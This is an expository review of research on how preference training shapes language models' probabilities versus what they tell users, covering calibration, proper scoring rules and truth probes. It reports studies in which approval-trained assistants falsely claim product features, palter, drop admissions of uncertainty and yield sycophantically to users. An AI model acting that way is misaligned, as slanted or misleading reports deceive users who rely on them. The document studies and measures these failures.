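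Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, deliberately combines preference and prediction. It describes a preference as an expectation, so a person who likes to be warm predicts that she will be warm and lights a fire to make the prediction come true. Millidge and colleagues contrast this with control as inference, which represents success with a separate variable and so can leave the world model accurate. Active inference builds value into the world model, which then favours predictions of whatever the agent prefers. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) write in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the standard version treats preferences as a prior over desired outcomes, which inference conditions on but never updates.

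A biased prediction of warmth does little harm to someone who can light a fire, because they can make the prediction true. A biased prediction about a treatment is harder to defend, because encouraging words don't change what the drug does (placebo effects aside). If training on approval makes a language model's probabilities resemble the expectations of active inference, the resemblance is harmless only for outcomes that the model's own words can bring about.

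### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

Even if training changes only what a model says, those words become part of the input for what it writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records don't include what the expert was told. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

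If the model chooses for itself, it has no reason to favour either box and picks one at random. It then applies the inference it learned from the expert and becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half.

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden facts behind them. For a hidden fact $h$, an action $a$ and a later observation $o$, the two calculations are

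$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(h)\, P(a \mid h)\, P(o \mid h, a),$$

$$P(h \mid do(a), o) \propto P(h)\, P(o \mid h, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid h)$ accounts for the evidence that someone else's choice provides. It belongs in the first calculation, where an informed expert chose the action, but not in the second, where the model chose it. In a simulation with five slot machines, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence picked the same poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only 5 times. Models that treated their choices as interventions kept exploring and tended to find the best machine.

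The same paper contains an example similar to the treatment one. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a planner that conditions on reaching its goal picks up false information about the hidden facts. They also apply the argument to language models, where the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. A model that also treats its own words as observations will draw false conclusions about the hidden facts. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation contains a lot of information about those facts, and large when it contains little and the model can't find out more.

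Ortega and colleagues do not combine this with preference training. Suppose informed writers say "it works" 90 per cent of the time when a treatment works and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A base model that gives the treatment a 0.3 probability of working imitates these writers and writes "it works" with probability 0.34. If it then treats its own sentence as an informed writer's verdict, its probability that the treatment works rises to 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, and it writes the rest of the answer, on doses and trials, accordingly. If it writes "it doesn't work" instead, the probability falls to 0.05. Averaged over many answers, the probability is still 0.30.

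If raters reward only the opening sentence, with an approval term of 1.39 in favour of "it works", the ideal result raises the probability of that sentence from 0.34 to 0.67 and leaves the base model's probabilities for everything after it unchanged. The average probability implied by the rest of the answer still rises from 0.30 to 0.55, because the rest now follows "it works" about twice as often. The discussion of the trials therefore becomes more favourable, even though the raters never looked at it. If the model treated its first sentence as an action, the average would have stayed at 0.30.

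### Whether language models make this mistake

Douglas and colleagues give an example of how the mistake might look in a chat. A model asked who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats the guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer, and builds on it. They suggest correcting this by training the model further on its own outputs. They tested the idea with a simulated padlock of 15 switches, the last five of which had a different secret setting in every game. A small model learned from experts who knew the code, so it predicted that the lock would open whenever it had set the switches, even though it was guessing. After the model was trained on its own attempts, labelled by whether the lock had opened, the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

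Douglas and colleagues think that preference training may work the same way because it also uses the model's own outputs, but they did not test this on full-scale language models. Unlike a padlock, which stays shut when the code is wrong, a rater who can't check a claim may approve a wrong answer. Training on such ratings would teach a model that people tend to be pleased when it writes "it works", but would not correct its error about the treatment.

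*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some evidence that models respond to claims in their own reasoning. While a model was reasoning about its next move in a grid, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that it had looked again and that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched every time when it had been less than 70 per cent set on its first choice, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when it had been at least 95 per cent set on it. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form indicated that the content mattered, not just the extra text. These results are consistent with the model treating the sentence as evidence, but it may also have followed the sentence as a kind of instruction.

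A model has to recognise its own words before it can discount them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely models spread their probabilities over the next token. Each of five tuned models spread them less when reading its own answers than when reading the other models' answers to the same questions. A base version of Llama showed almost no difference. In OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, the difference appeared after the imitation stage, but only in the assistant's turn. After preference training, it extended to other text.

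These results show that post-training can give a model the information it needs to tell actions from observations, but not that the model uses it to avoid the error. A model's predictions could narrow after its own text because it treats that text as evidence or because it is carrying out a plan. G. and Lindsey also found signs of planning. When asked for an interesting food, for instance, tuned models had largely settled on one before writing the first word. A model that settles its verdict on a treatment in advance might slant both its opening sentence and its account of the trials to fit that verdict, without inferring either from the other. Most of the detailed tests used a single Llama model and simple prompts.

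### Which case fits a language model

G. and Lindsey note that post-training usually trains a model only on the assistant's words, which is the strongest reason to expect only slanted reports. Suppose a developer keeps only conversations that patients approved of, and each ends with the patient saying whether the treatment helped. Suppose also that it helped in 63 per cent of these conversations but in 30 per cent of all conversations. A model trained on every word would learn to predict recovery 63 per cent of the time, which is the error of exact conditioning. A model trained only on the assistant's words would not learn that figure, because the assistant spoke before anyone knew the result. Leaving out the user's words therefore has much the same effect as Levine's repair.

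But the repair works because the world model is a separate part that training can't change. A language model has no such part. It uses the same weights to judge a treatment, summarize the trials and predict what a patient will say next, so a change that makes one of these outputs more optimistic may affect the others. In the coin test that Marks and colleagues describe, a tuned model's preferences affected its forecast of the user's words, which suggests that this can happen.

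Levine's decision-maker can also only accept or refuse a gamble, not make statements about the odds. A language model mostly makes statements, and some of them describe the evidence for others. If raters like encouraging summaries of trials, training changes the summaries as well as the conclusions drawn from them. A model that reasons in writing before it answers then takes its own slanted summary as input, much as Caplin and Leahy's agents reason correctly from evidence they have misread.

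A language model could therefore fall between the two cases. With the numbers above, exact conditioning would make the model forecast recovery at 0.63 everywhere, including in a new conversation with a researcher who has no stake in the answer. If the model only slanted its reports, its forecasts would all stay at 0.30. If it slanted its reports and then treated its own words as evidence, it would forecast 0.30 in the new conversation but 0.79 in any conversation where it had already written "it works".

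## What tuned models say, compared with the probabilities they give

A model can give the same answer because it slants its report or because its credence has changed. Telling these apart requires knowing both what the model tells a user about a claim and what probability it gives the claim when asked more neutrally. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both in a shopping assistant, before and after training that rewarded customer satisfaction.

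### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

Liang and colleagues used 1,200 scenarios in which an online shop's assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The customer sees three products and their prices, while the assistant also has a table of features, possibly with gaps. In the three versions of each scenario, the table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or doesn't specify. They chose the cheapest product because a customer should be most pleased to get the right feature at the lowest price, and so most disappointed by an honest "no". Another language model then classified each answer as claiming that the product has the feature, claiming that it doesn't, or expressing uncertainty.

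The tuned models were small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group. They had learned from immediate feedback, in which an evaluator rates the conversation before finding out whether the purchased product has the feature the customer wanted. The evaluator can be a person or another language model standing in for the customer, so the ratings may reflect a model's prediction of what customers like. Neither kind of evaluator can check whether an answer is true before rating it, so they can reward answers that only sound true.

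In one scenario, the customer wants an OLED television. The table doesn't specify the panel type of two sets and lists the third as LED. Before the training, Llama 2 reported this and offered to look for other options. Afterwards, it told the customer that the two unspecified sets could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

These are the results for Llama 3. The last two columns are not in the paper. One gives the change in positive claims (claims that the product has the feature) in log-odds, and the other gives the percentage expected if training had added the average shift, about 2.55, in every case.

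| What the table showed | Positive claims before | Positive claims after | Shift in log-odds | Expected with a constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 1.8 | 98.9% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 3.0 | 77.2% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 2.8 | 63.1% |

The reweighting formula predicts a constant shift if the reward for a positive claim doesn't depend on the facts. This prediction fits fairly well, since the shifts for unspecified and absent features are close. Liang and colleagues tested whether training had multiplied the odds of a false or unsupported positive claim by the same factor in both cases, and found that it hadn't. But the factors were about 21 and 16, so the difference is small compared with the overall effect.

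The shift of 1.8 for features that were present is too low for sampling error to explain. Part of the reason may be that the percentage was already near its ceiling. A shift of 2.9 would have raised it to 99.2, and errors in classifying one or two answers in a hundred would be enough to lower that to 97.8. Unfinished training may also explain the low shift, since log-odds move more slowly when a probability is close to 0 or 1. In the two-answer model of training without a penalty, enough training to reach 84.5 per cent for unspecified features would give about 69 per cent for absent ones and 95 per cent for present ones. This matches the order of the three shifts but underestimates the percentage for present features. Llama 2 showed the same order, with shifts of about 1.7, 2.6 and 2.4.

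Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the assistant's claims followed the table, using a statistic called Cramér's V that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, which they interpret as growing indifference to the truth. But adding the constant shift to the original figures would alone lower the statistic to about 0.31. The table still strongly influenced the answers after training, when the log-odds of a positive claim were 3.0 higher for present features than for absent ones, compared with 4.0 higher before. Most of the fall therefore comes from the large shift toward saying yes, which made positive claims so common that the facts could make little visible difference.

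With this bonus, the assistant's good news gives a customer almost no information. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say the product had a feature when it did as when it didn't. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. Bad news stayed informative: the assistant was about 17 times as likely to say the feature was missing when that was true as when it was false, and about 20 times as likely after training (a rough figure, because the false claims were so rare). The imaginary raters who enjoyed welcome answers led to the same asymmetry.

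The evaluators also seem to have disliked uncertainty. When the table didn't specify the feature, the share of answers that admitted this fell from 62.3 to 9.7 per cent, while the share that wrongly said the product lacked it fell only from 16.8 to 5.8 per cent. Admissions of uncertainty became rarer relative to a plain "no" in all three conditions, so training did more than favour good news over bad.

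Counting claims misses answers that mislead without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, as when a seller praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering increased by 57.8 per cent in the shop, and the customer loss associated with it nearly doubled, while the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, paltering rose by only 7.9 per cent and three other misleading styles by 9 to 10 per cent.

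### Confused about the truth or uncommitted to it

Liang and colleagues measured what the assistant believed by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and taking the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. After training, the assistant claimed features much more often, especially where this probability was low. They conclude that the model was no longer committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it, which would make this a case of slanted reports.

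They summarise the gap in a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth:

$$BI = 1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the multiple-choice probability and the claim, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with the measured belief. An index near 0 means that they follow it closely or consistently contradict it, as a systematic liar's would. Training raised the index by 0.285.

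Like Cramér's V, the index rises when training adds a constant bonus. If a model gives half of all claims a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and asserts them at those rates, its index is 0.2. Adding an approval term of 3 to the log-odds of asserting each claim raises the index to about 0.58, although the model's beliefs affect those log-odds as much as before. A higher index can therefore reflect a strong bias toward asserting claims rather than indifference to whether they are true.

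A more basic objection is that the multiple-choice answer also comes from the tuned model. Training may have left it unchanged only because customers don't ask multiple-choice questions, in which case the gap shows that a habit learned in conversation didn't carry over to an exam format. If the habit partly carried over, the measured belief already includes some of the approval term. Probes read a model's internal activations instead of asking it questions, but they have their own problems. The shop setting also makes it easy for a belief to survive training, because the feature table is in the prompt and the model can look up the answer. A credence about whether a supplement works has to come from the same weights that training changes.

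### Weighing information against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, avoid the problem of measuring belief by telling the model what the speaker thinks. Someone has baked a cake, for example, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The model chooses what the speaker would say from eight remarks, such as "terrible", "not amazing" and "good". The researchers then fit a model of polite speech that cognitive scientists developed for people. In its simplest form, a speaker whose true opinion is $s$ chooses a remark $u$ with probability proportional to

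$$\exp\left(\alpha\left[\varphi \log P(s \mid u) + (1-\varphi)\, V(u)\right]\right).$$

$P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener gives to the speaker's true opinion after hearing the remark, and $V(u)$ is the number of stars she expects. The weight φ measures how much the speaker cares about informing rather than pleasing her, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best remark.

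Suppose "terrible" leads the listener to put a probability of 0.8 on one star and 0.2 on two, while "not amazing" makes her think one to four stars are equally likely. "Terrible" is more informative, but "not amazing" leads her to expect 2.5 stars instead of 1.2. With these numbers, a speaker prefers "terrible" only if φ is above about 0.53.

The formula adds accuracy and pleasantness in the exponent, much as credence and approval add in a tuned model's log-odds. Murthy and colleagues can separate accuracy from pleasantness because they vary the star rating and observe how the choice of remark changes.

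The full model adds the speaker's concern for how they come across, and φ then describes the balance between informativeness and kindness that they want to project. For people, φ was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when trying to be kind. Among commercial models from 2024 and 2025, φ was about 0.2 higher in versions that reasoned before answering than in those that didn't.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights during preference training, using two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers' comparisons, led to more weight on pleasing the listener than training on AI-generated feedback did, as one would expect if the approval term reflects what the raters liked. But the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method.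 The researchers had expected a sycophantic model to give weight to seeming kind but little to informing or pleasing the listener, and found no strong example of this.

The starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so some effects of that training may have been present before the experiment began. The prompt also fixes the speaker's opinion by stating it, so the experiment studies only what the models report and can't show whether approval would have changed the opinion.

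### Why base models are calibrated

If approval changes a model's probabilities, those probabilities may no longer match how often its answers are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask why base models should be calibrated about answers, since pretraining only scores their predictions of tokens. To measure a model's confidence, they sample 50 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The largest group's share of the 50 answers is the model's confidence in that answer.

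Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60 per cent of the time on questions where its confidence is 70 per cent. The model could reduce its pretraining loss by lowering the log-odds of its leading answer by 0.44 whenever its confidence is 70 per cent. With a single alternative answer, the average loss on these questions would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after pretraining. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would reduce its loss.

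The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy if the model can predict its own mix of answers before it starts writing. A model can plausibly make that prediction when asked for the capital of France, but not when asked for the result of a long calculation. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for answers that follow step-by-step reasoning.

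The adjustment in the proof multiplies the probabilities of some texts by an exponential factor and then rescales, and reward training changes a model in the same way. An approval term of 0.44 would raise a calibrated probability of 0.6 to 0.7. Pretraining would undo that change because the change makes the model worse at predicting correct answers. Nothing in the reward objective would undo it, so preference training removes the reason to expect calibration. A tuned model could still be calibrated if its rewards happened to favour calibration.

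Even for base models, the theory applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it may fail on questions about common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA.

### What happens to calibration after training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference. Many of the models with post-training were miscalibrated, and they were usually overconfident. Of three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one trained only to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. The third, which was trained further by direct preference optimization, was significantly worse, so the preference training seems to have caused the decline in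 this case.

Overconfidence on trivia questions could come from reward training, which tends to concentrate on a single answer, or from raters' liking for an assured tone. It doesn't show that the model had started to treat welcome claims as more probable, because few people hope for a particular answer to a trivia question. A more direct test would use questions where people do hope for one answer, and measure calibration separately for welcome and unwelcome answers.

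There is little public evidence on how well calibrated the most capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented the effect of preference training on calibration, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This could be because models treat their own words as evidence, though other explanations are possible.

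Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to isolate the effect of sycophancy by rewarding a model, Qwen3-8B, for agreeing with errors. Each prompt contained a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The model gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and gained 0.2 for a noncommittal response, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely". Sahoo then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user did not suggest an answer. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. Neither this difference nor the difference from a version trained on correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41, respectively).

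This null result is weak evidence that rewarding agreement does not change credences. Sahoo estimates that detecting a rise of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Training was also short, and the model resisted it. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample conversations, and answers that a model rarely gives are hard to reinforce. Sahoo attributes the resistance to instruction tuning, so the model was probably not a true base model before this training.

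Even a larger study with the same result would leave two explanations open. The model might have learned to agree with users while keeping its credences, or it might have learned a rule that applies only when a user states a view. Because the test questions did not include a user's view, the experiment can show whether rewarding agreement damages calibration in general, but not whether the model's credence in a claim changes when a user endorses it.

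### Rewards for honest probabilities

Approval need not be the reward. If someone can eventually find out whether a claim is true, developers can reward a model for the probability it states. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which one expects the best score by stating one's true credence. The best-known example is the Brier score. If a model states a probability $q$, the penalty is $(q-1)^2$ when the claim is true and $q^2$ when it is false. With a credence of $p$, the expected penalty is

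$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. For a model with a credence of 0.3 that the supplement works, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.3 and 0.30 if it states a more encouraging 0.6.

Adding approval to the reward brings back the bias. Suppose raters like high numbers, and the model earns an extra 0.2 times the probability it states. The best report is then 0.4 instead of 0.3. More generally, an extra reward of $cq$ for stating probability $q$ raises the best report by $c/2$ regardless of the evidence, as long as the result stays below 1.

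Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score to train models that give both an answer and a confidence. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. One might worry that it would choose an answer it knew to be wrong and state zero confidence, which carries no penalty. But an honest model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right expects

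$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score, which resembles the pretraining penalty, is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in this combination. With it, an answer that has a 0.6 chance of being right earns about 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for the Brier score and extends to other bounded scoring rules.

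In their experiments, a small Qwen base model answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0 per cent and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error the model would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Adding the Brier score gave nearly the same accuracy, 62.1 per cent, but a calibration error of only 0.03. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other sets of questions, the base model had an average calibration error of 0.40, compared with 0.46 after training on the paragraph task with correctness alone and 0.21 after training on it with the Brier score added.

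The model trained only on correctness was never rewarded for approval, but its stated confidence was still useless. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from knowledge or a lucky guess, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish them. Poor calibration after training is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has learned raters' preferences.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that rewards of this kind calibrate "a reporting interface" rather than the model's uncertainty about the answer. When they trained a Llama model with Damani and colleagues' method, it stated different levels of confidence for answers that meant the same thing. The distinction between credences and reports therefore applies even to a method designed to make reports honest.

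Their alternative uses the spread of a model's answers. The model writes several answers to each question and is rewarded for correct ones. Right answers earn more if they agree with the others, and wrong answers earn more if they disagree. Across four sets of questions, the Llama model had an average calibration error of 0.108 with this method, compared with 0.173 before training and 0.163 for stated confidence under Damani and colleagues' method.

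However, this reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model's leading answer is right 60 per cent of the time, its other answers are scattered and wrong, and it can't tell when the leading answer is right. If correctness and agreement are rewarded equally, the model gets the highest reward by always giving the leading answer, so it would appear certain while being right only 60 per cent of the time. The improvement is useful in practice, but the method works by changing which answers the model gives. It doesn't show that either the original spread of answers or the new one is the model's true credence.

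All these methods need someone to supply the truth. Some questions have an answer key, and for others one can wait for the outcome. *RLHS* suggests still using approval but asking for it later. After a customer decides what to buy, a simulation shows whether the product has the feature the customer wanted, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing this. False encouragement should earn less approval once its consequences are visible. For the memory supplement, waiting for the outcome would be slower and less decisive, because a person who takes it can't easily tell what her memory would have been like without it.

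### Learning probabilities before applying preferences

Another approach is to keep preferences out of the estimate and apply them when someone makes a decision. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an economic argument for this. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether a treatment will work, but gives errors on treatments that work a weight of $w_1$ and errors on treatments that don't a weight of $w_0$. If the evidence supports a probability of $q$, the report $s$ that minimises the weighted loss satisfies

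$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{w_1}{w_0}.$$

The weights add a constant to the log-odds, just as approval does. Counting errors on effective treatments 7.4 times as heavily adds 2 to the log-odds, the same amount that the approval term added in the supplement example.

Anyone who knows the weights can subtract the constant, so this step alone loses no information. Information is lost because the weights also affect what the model learns. Training has limited data and capacity, and developers usually penalise complexity, so a model learns the distinctions that reduce its training loss most. Gans argues that weighting can reduce the value of learning some of these distinctions, and no later correction can recover one that the model never learned.

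For example, suppose a treatment has a 0.7 chance of success for half of patients and a 0.1 chance for the rest. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If a model gives a separate estimate for each group, a doctor treats only the first group and gains an average of 0.2 across all patients. If the model merges the groups and reports 0.4 for everyone, its estimates are still calibrated, but she treats nobody and gains nothing.

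Gans proves that, under two fairly demanding conditions, learning probabilities without preferences is at least as good for every later decision as learning them with preferences included. The first condition is that weighting the training by preferences makes additional information less valuable to the training process. Gans notes that this can fail for common choices of weights. The second is that one of the two resulting predictors is at least as informative as the other in a strict sense. The theorem covers estimates of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is acceptable, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that writes text.

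Gans is more ambivalent about preference training itself. Such training can improve results when the reward measures the right thing and everyone's aims stay the same. When aims differ or change, building one set of preferences into the model makes it less useful to people with other preferences, and if the reward is wrong, training can amplify the error. People considering the memory supplement have different aims. Someone who can easily afford it might try it at a 0.3 probability that it works, while someone worried about side effects might want 0.8, so an estimate that already includes the raters' hopes serves neither well.

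Separating the two steps also makes more work for users, who have to turn a probability into a decision. Gans cites a 2023 study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments. If probabilities take too much effort to use, a model with built-in preferences can lead to better decisions even though it contains less information. But a simpler display may be enough. An assistant could say "probably not" for a probability of 0.3 and show the number to anyone who asks.

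## What happens to truth inside the network

A multiple-choice answer also comes from the tuned model, so researchers have searched a model's internal activations, before it answers, for what it holds true.

A language model processes a prompt in several dozen layers. In each layer, it computes an internal state for every token, represented as a list of several thousand numbers. A token's state can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the last token's state in the last layer. If a prompt gives a statement and then asks whether it is true, information about the statement has to reach the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer. The network could therefore contain accurate information in one place and fail to use it in another.

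### How a probe finds a direction

To build a probe for truth, researchers run a model on many statements that they know to be true or false and record its state at one layer and position. The simplest kind of probe subtracts the average state for the false statements from the average state for the true ones:

$$t = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}.$$

The result is a direction in the space of possible states. The probe scores a new state by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in $t$ and adding up the products. Suppose states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then $t$ is (2, −1), the average true statement scores 5 and the average false one scores 0. A new statement with the state (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so the probe classifies it as true. Other probes use logistic regression,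 which finds the weights that best predict the labels. Researchers test both kinds of probe on statements that weren't used to build them, preferably about other subjects.

Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model does. While the model is running, the researchers add a multiple of $t$ to its state,

$$h' = h + \lambda t,$$

and see whether the answer changes. In the example, adding $t$ once to the average false state (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the average true state. If the model now answers "true" to a false statement, its answer depends on something that lies along that direction.

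### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's internal states, but the model may not use it. Those states have to encode the prompt's words, so a probe may detect anything that follows fairly directly from those words, even if no later part of the network uses it.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a Gemma 2 model about 950 situations with social pressure to agree, and used standing instructions to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, a probe distinguished these kinds of sycophancy every time, while a classifier given only the responses was right 58 per cent of the time. Probes were still 96.7 per cent accurate when the situation alone supplied the motive. But removing the directions that captured each kind changed the model's predictions less than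 7 per cent as much as wiping out the whole layer did.

Adding the same directions to a neutral run was far more effective, reproducing 98 per cent of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. The directions can therefore produce the behaviour without being necessary for it, probably because the network carries the same information in several places. So neither a failed removal nor successful steering shows whether a model normally uses some information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also cites evidence that an intervention can change an answer through a different pathway from the one the researchers intended.

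### A truth direction that survives post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that a truth direction from the base model still works in the tuned model. It should have stopped working if post-training had replaced the model's representation of truth with one of what pleases people.

The researchers compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's final Instruct version, and with a separate version that other developers had trained only to imitate example responses. The test statements were short and factual, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", and covered cities, inventors, Spanish translations, kinds of animals, chemical symbols and general facts. The researchers trained each probe on five of these sets and tested it on the sixth.

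On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe did about as well as the Instruct model's own. It correctly classified 95.9 per cent of the statements on cities, against 94.7 per cent for the Instruct model's probe, and 80.9 per cent of the general facts, against 82.5 per cent. All the gaps were below 4 percentage points. The base model's direction also worked for steering the Instruct model. Du and colleagues measured how far adding a direction moved the model towards complete confidence in the opposite answer. For cities, the Instruct model's own direction covered 88 per cent of that distance and the base model's covered 90 per cent. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

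The method can detect a change when there is one. Du and colleagues also looked for a direction that makes a model refuse requests. The Instruct model refused every harmless request in the test when they added its own refusal direction, but only 8 per cent when they added the base model's.

Even so, a model's belief in a particular claim could change while the truth direction stays the same. Suppose that true statements score around 5 on a probe and false ones around 0, both before and after preference training, but the claim that the memory supplement works moves from 1 to 4. The probe's accuracy on cities and chemical symbols wouldn't change, although the network would now represent the welcome claim much like a true one. Detecting this would require scoring welcome and unwelcome claims with the same probe before and after training, but Du and colleagues used claims that hardly anyone has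 a stake in.

They also found that copying the internal state for a fact from the base model into the tuned model almost always carried the fact over, but copying it in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones during post-training.

### Answers that give way to the user

Cases where a user favours a particular answer are a harder test for truth probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first asked models multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics to learn the models' own answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography that presented the user as an expert (a physics professor at Stanford, for example) who preferred a certain option. If the model switched from its own answer to the user's, they counted the new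 answer as a sycophantic lie. The comparison cases used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it had been more confident. The reweighting formula would predict this effect of confidence, since the same approval term shifts a confident answer less, but so would almost any account of persuasion.

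Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary truths and falsehoods about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fictional worlds. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen dishonest one, so guessing gives 0.5. In two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, the probes detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the tuned versions. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together still worked well in the tuned models.

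After tuning, a sycophantic answer looks less like an ordinary falsehood inside the network, but a suitable probe can still detect it. In Qwen models, this change appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly, so the result may depend partly on the probe's design.

Ying and colleagues take this to mean that chat models represent their own sycophancy separately from other kinds of falsehood. Another explanation is that the expert persuaded the tuned models. Someone who learns that a physics professor prefers option D can reasonably become more confident in D. If a model became more confident in D for the same reason, an ordinary truth probe would be right not to flag the answer as false. The joint probe counts somewhat against this explanation, because it shows that the network still distinguishes between answers it took from the user and answers it would have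 given anyway. But the network could make that distinction without representing the user's answer as false.

The steering results were less clear. In Llama 8B, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while steering along the direction common to all the kinds lowered them by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the best direction for detecting every kind of lie may not be one the model uses to answer questions.

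Both teams studied Llama 3.1 8B, and their results are compatible because the direction that separates plain truths from plain falsehoods can stay the same while the model's internal states for answers given under pressure move away from it.

### Swapping parts between checkpoints

Laubrock tried to separate what a network represents from its *read-out*, the step that turns internal information into an answer. The study compared probe results with the model's answers, then moved parts of one version of the model into another version.

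In the main task, six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured their *sensitivity*, written d′, which depends only on how well a score ranks AI texts above human ones. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 1 means the score correctly ranks a random pair of one AI text and one human text 76 per cent of the time. A negative d′ means the score ranks more than half of such pairs backwards, which a general bias towards one answer can't cause.

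Probes detected authorship with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the information was easy to extract from the text. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and many were below it. Post-training lowered their sensitivity by a further 0.34 on average. Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

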